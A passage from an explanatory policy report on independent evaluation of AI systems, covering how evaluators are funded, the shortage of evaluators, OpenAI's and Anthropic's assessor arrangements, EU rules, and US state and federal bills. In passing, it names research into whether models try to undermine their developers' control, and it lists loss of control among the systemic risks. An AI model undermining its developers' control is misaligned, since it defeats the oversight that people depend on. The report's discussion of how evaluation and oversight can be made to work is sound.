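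Part of the fund would pay for repeat tests, which neither the companies nor the original evaluators could veto. The trial in Gujarat used similar back-checks, but they may deter AI evaluators less. If the fund repeated a random 20 percent of assessments, an evaluator that wrongly passed ten systems would have only an 11 percent chance (0.8¹⁰) of escaping every check. An evaluator that did only two assessments a year and wrongly passed both would have a 64 percent chance of escaping that year, so the fund would probably need to repeat a much larger share.

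A mandatory fund also takes time to build. Besides the licensing body and the administrator, Kalkar and colleagues propose institutions to certify individual evaluators, validate test methods and settle disputes over access. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes combining accreditation and funding in one institution. This would be simpler, but an institution that had assigned a weak evaluator might hesitate to remove that evaluator's accreditation, because doing so would mean admitting its own mistake.

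#### The shortage of evaluators

None of these ways to pay creates more qualified people immediately. According to Kalkar and colleagues, nobody has yet set up the criteria or institutions to certify AI evaluators. They suggest proficiency tests like those for forensic laboratories, some hidden in routine work so evaluators don't know which cases are tests.

Until there are more evaluators, strict rules on independence will conflict with the need for expertise. Suppose eight organisations could test a new model, but three do other business with the developer and two are busy working for its rivals. The administrator would have three to choose from. If one of them did poor work, the licensing body might hesitate to remove it, because that would leave only two.

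### Current arrangements at Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI promised "editorial independence" a few days later. But in private talks both companies sought significant control over publication, according to two anonymous sources quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026).

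Measures discussed for protecting trade secrets included having company employees watch the evaluators work and barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. The second measure could protect secrets without affecting what evaluators publish, but it would worsen the shortage of evaluators. Redactions are harder to settle because a detail that a company considers a trade secret may also be important evidence about risk.

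Anthropic can't veto METR's risk analysis, but other evaluators may have less freedom. Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026), a summary of the Reuters story, says that Anthropic admitted approving reports by new evaluators and that OpenAI defended redactions that protect confidential information.

Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they assess. Its choice of Accenture, a major customer, appears to break the open letter's rule against evaluators having other significant business with that company.

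OpenAI published principles for outside assessors in September. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they include time to fix problems before publication. A delay makes sense when a report would teach people how to attack a system, but it needs a firm deadline so that the developer can't postpone an embarrassing report indefinitely.

The four assessors named in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* work on different terms. Apollo has a team of six for four months and will investigate whether models try to undermine their developers' control (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). Transluce has six weeks on site to review OpenAI's own alignment tests (Transluce, *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*).

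Critics consider this less than the employee-like access that Sam Altman promised. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety group Nightingale, says the assessors have very narrow scopes and none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, so an employee with a private concern might stay silent.

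OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Apollo also has the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. This should let readers see which questions it couldn't investigate, though it doesn't give Apollo more access.

### European rules

#### The Code of Practice for general-purpose models

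The EU AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, but not to use outside evaluators. The requirement for outside evaluators is in Appendix 3.5 of the safety and security chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code that developers can sign to show that they comply with the Act.

Under Appendix 3.5, signatories must have qualified independent evaluators test a model for each systemic risk, as well as testing it themselves. Systemic risks include help with biological weapons and loss of control over the model. The evaluators need expertise in the risk, experience in testing models and suitable information security. Developers can't store or analyse the evaluators' test questions and answers without permission, which protects held-out test sets.

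The appendix lets a developer skip the outside test in two cases. The first is when the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already gone through the full process. The second is when the developer searches early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and can't find a qualified evaluator. In the second case, the developer must take the extra uncertainty into account when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

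Both exceptions are reasonable in principle, but the developer first judges whether a model is similar enough, and the second exception could become a common excuse because evaluators are scarce. Much depends on who counts as qualified and independent. The EU's AI Office held a workshop on this question, and the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports the results.

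#### High-risk systems

The AI Act has separate rules for AI systems in high-risk uses. For most of the uses it lists, including hiring, credit scoring and education, developers assess their own systems and declare that they comply. No outsider has to check the result before the system goes on sale.

Biometric systems, such as face recognition, are the main exception. If a developer fully applies the official European standards, it can assess its own biometric system. Otherwise it must use a notified body, an outside organisation that a national authority has approved. AI in products such as medical devices follows the existing rules for those products, which often require a notified body too.

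A notified body mainly reviews the developer's documents and quality controls. If it isn't satisfied with the developer's tests, it has to run its own. The Act requires notified bodies to be independent of the developer's competitors as well as of the developer, which closes one of the gaps that Bak-Coleman found in AEF-1. However, the developer chooses and pays the notified body, so it could still look for a lenient one.

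The EU has postponed these duties until December 2027 for the listed uses and August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

### American rules

#### State laws

Illinois has the strictest of the new state laws that Kalkar and colleagues describe. SB 315, enacted in July 2026, requires large developers of frontier models to have their catastrophic risk assessments independently audited every year from 2028. Auditors must be competent and financially independent of frontier companies. The law doesn't name an authority to designate auditors, which leaves more room for dispute over who qualifies.

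California passed two laws in September 2026 that regulate evaluators instead of developers. SB 813 lets organisations apply to the state's Government Operations Agency to be designated as independent verification organisations. Applicants must show expertise, independence and documented methods. AB 1405 requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029. Neither law requires developers to hire these evaluators, so they may have few customers.

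Under Connecticut's HB 5222, enacted in May 2026, the state can approve up to five organisations for a pilot in which they assess AI systems against the state's standards. Assessment is voluntary, but a company that passes can use the result as supporting evidence in a civil lawsuit, which may encourage companies to take part. Besides harming buyers, a lenient assessment could then weaken an injured customer's case in court.

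#### Federal proposals

Congress had considered several bills but passed none by early December 2026. A discussion draft from June, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, proposes that organisations licensed by CAISI audit frontier models twice a year. It would protect those organisations from lawsuits except over wilful misconduct. This addresses the open letter's concern about companies that sue their evaluators, but it would also protect careless evaluators. The draft would override some state laws on AI.

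The FRONTIER AI Act, introduced in July, would require very large developers to be assessed every six months by organisations licensed through the Department of Commerce.

Newer proposals would give the government more power. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) describes three, including a revised FRONTIER Act, that would let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would make developers get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies.

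For now, the main federal commitment is the voluntary White House accord of September 2026. Kalkar and colleagues fear that this form of self-regulation will weaken independent verification.

### The duty to be tested and the duty to act

A law can require a test without requiring anyone to respond to the result. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if the findings have little influence on companies' decisions. This worry seems realistic, because companies respond publicly to few outside findings.

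The table shows how the rules already adopted deal with both duties.

| Rule | Who must be tested, and when | By whom | What happens after a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code, Appendix 3.5 | Signatories' most powerful models, before release, with two exceptions | Qualified independent evaluators | The developer takes it into account and decides whether the risk is acceptable |
| EU AI Act, biometric systems that don't fully follow the standards | Every such system, before sale, from December 2027 | A notified body | The developer can't get the certificate it needs to sell the system |
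| EU AI Act, most other listed uses | Every such system, before sale, from December 2027 | The developer | The developer has to correct the system before declaring that it complies |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers, every year from 2028 | Competent, financially independent auditors | Kalkar and colleagues list no automatic restriction on the model |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Nobody | Designated organisations and registered auditors, if a company hires them | No required response |
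| Connecticut HB 5222 | Volunteers | Up to five approved organisations | The company doesn't get the supporting evidence for use in court |

Only the notified body runs something close to a compulsory acceptance test. It checks the system against requirements fixed in advance, and the developer can't sell the system without its certificate.

Developers that sign the Code of Practice promise to proceed with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable, using criteria they set themselves. If a developer ignored a serious outside finding, the European Commission could use its powers under the AI Act to evaluate the model itself and demand that the developer restrict or withdraw it.

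Lawmakers who create a duty to act also have to decide how bad a result must be to trigger it. According to Kalkar and colleagues, a draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress would have the government act only if an evaluation found an "imminent catastrophic risk". The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or loss of control, and be capable of killing at least 50 people or causing $1 billion in damage. The government would not act under the bill if an evaluator proved that a hiring tool rejected thousands of qualified applicants.

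A high threshold makes sense for an emergency order to shut down a model, since a false alarm would be very expensive. Smaller problems need a milder response. In the procedure Kalkar and colleagues propose, the evaluator would describe each serious fault and the evidence needed to show that the developer had fixed it. The company would have to repair the fault or explain why it disagreed. The evaluator would test the repair, and any unresolved fault would stay on the record. The company couldn't pass by withholding necessary information, because the evaluator could report that it had too little evidence to reach a conclusion.

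A stronger duty to act on an evaluator's findings also gives developers more reason to influence the evaluator. A critical report does little harm to a company that is free to ignore it, but one that blocks a release could end the product. If lawmakers let a test decide whether a system can go on sale, they should not let the developer choose the tester. The EU still lets developers choose their notified body.
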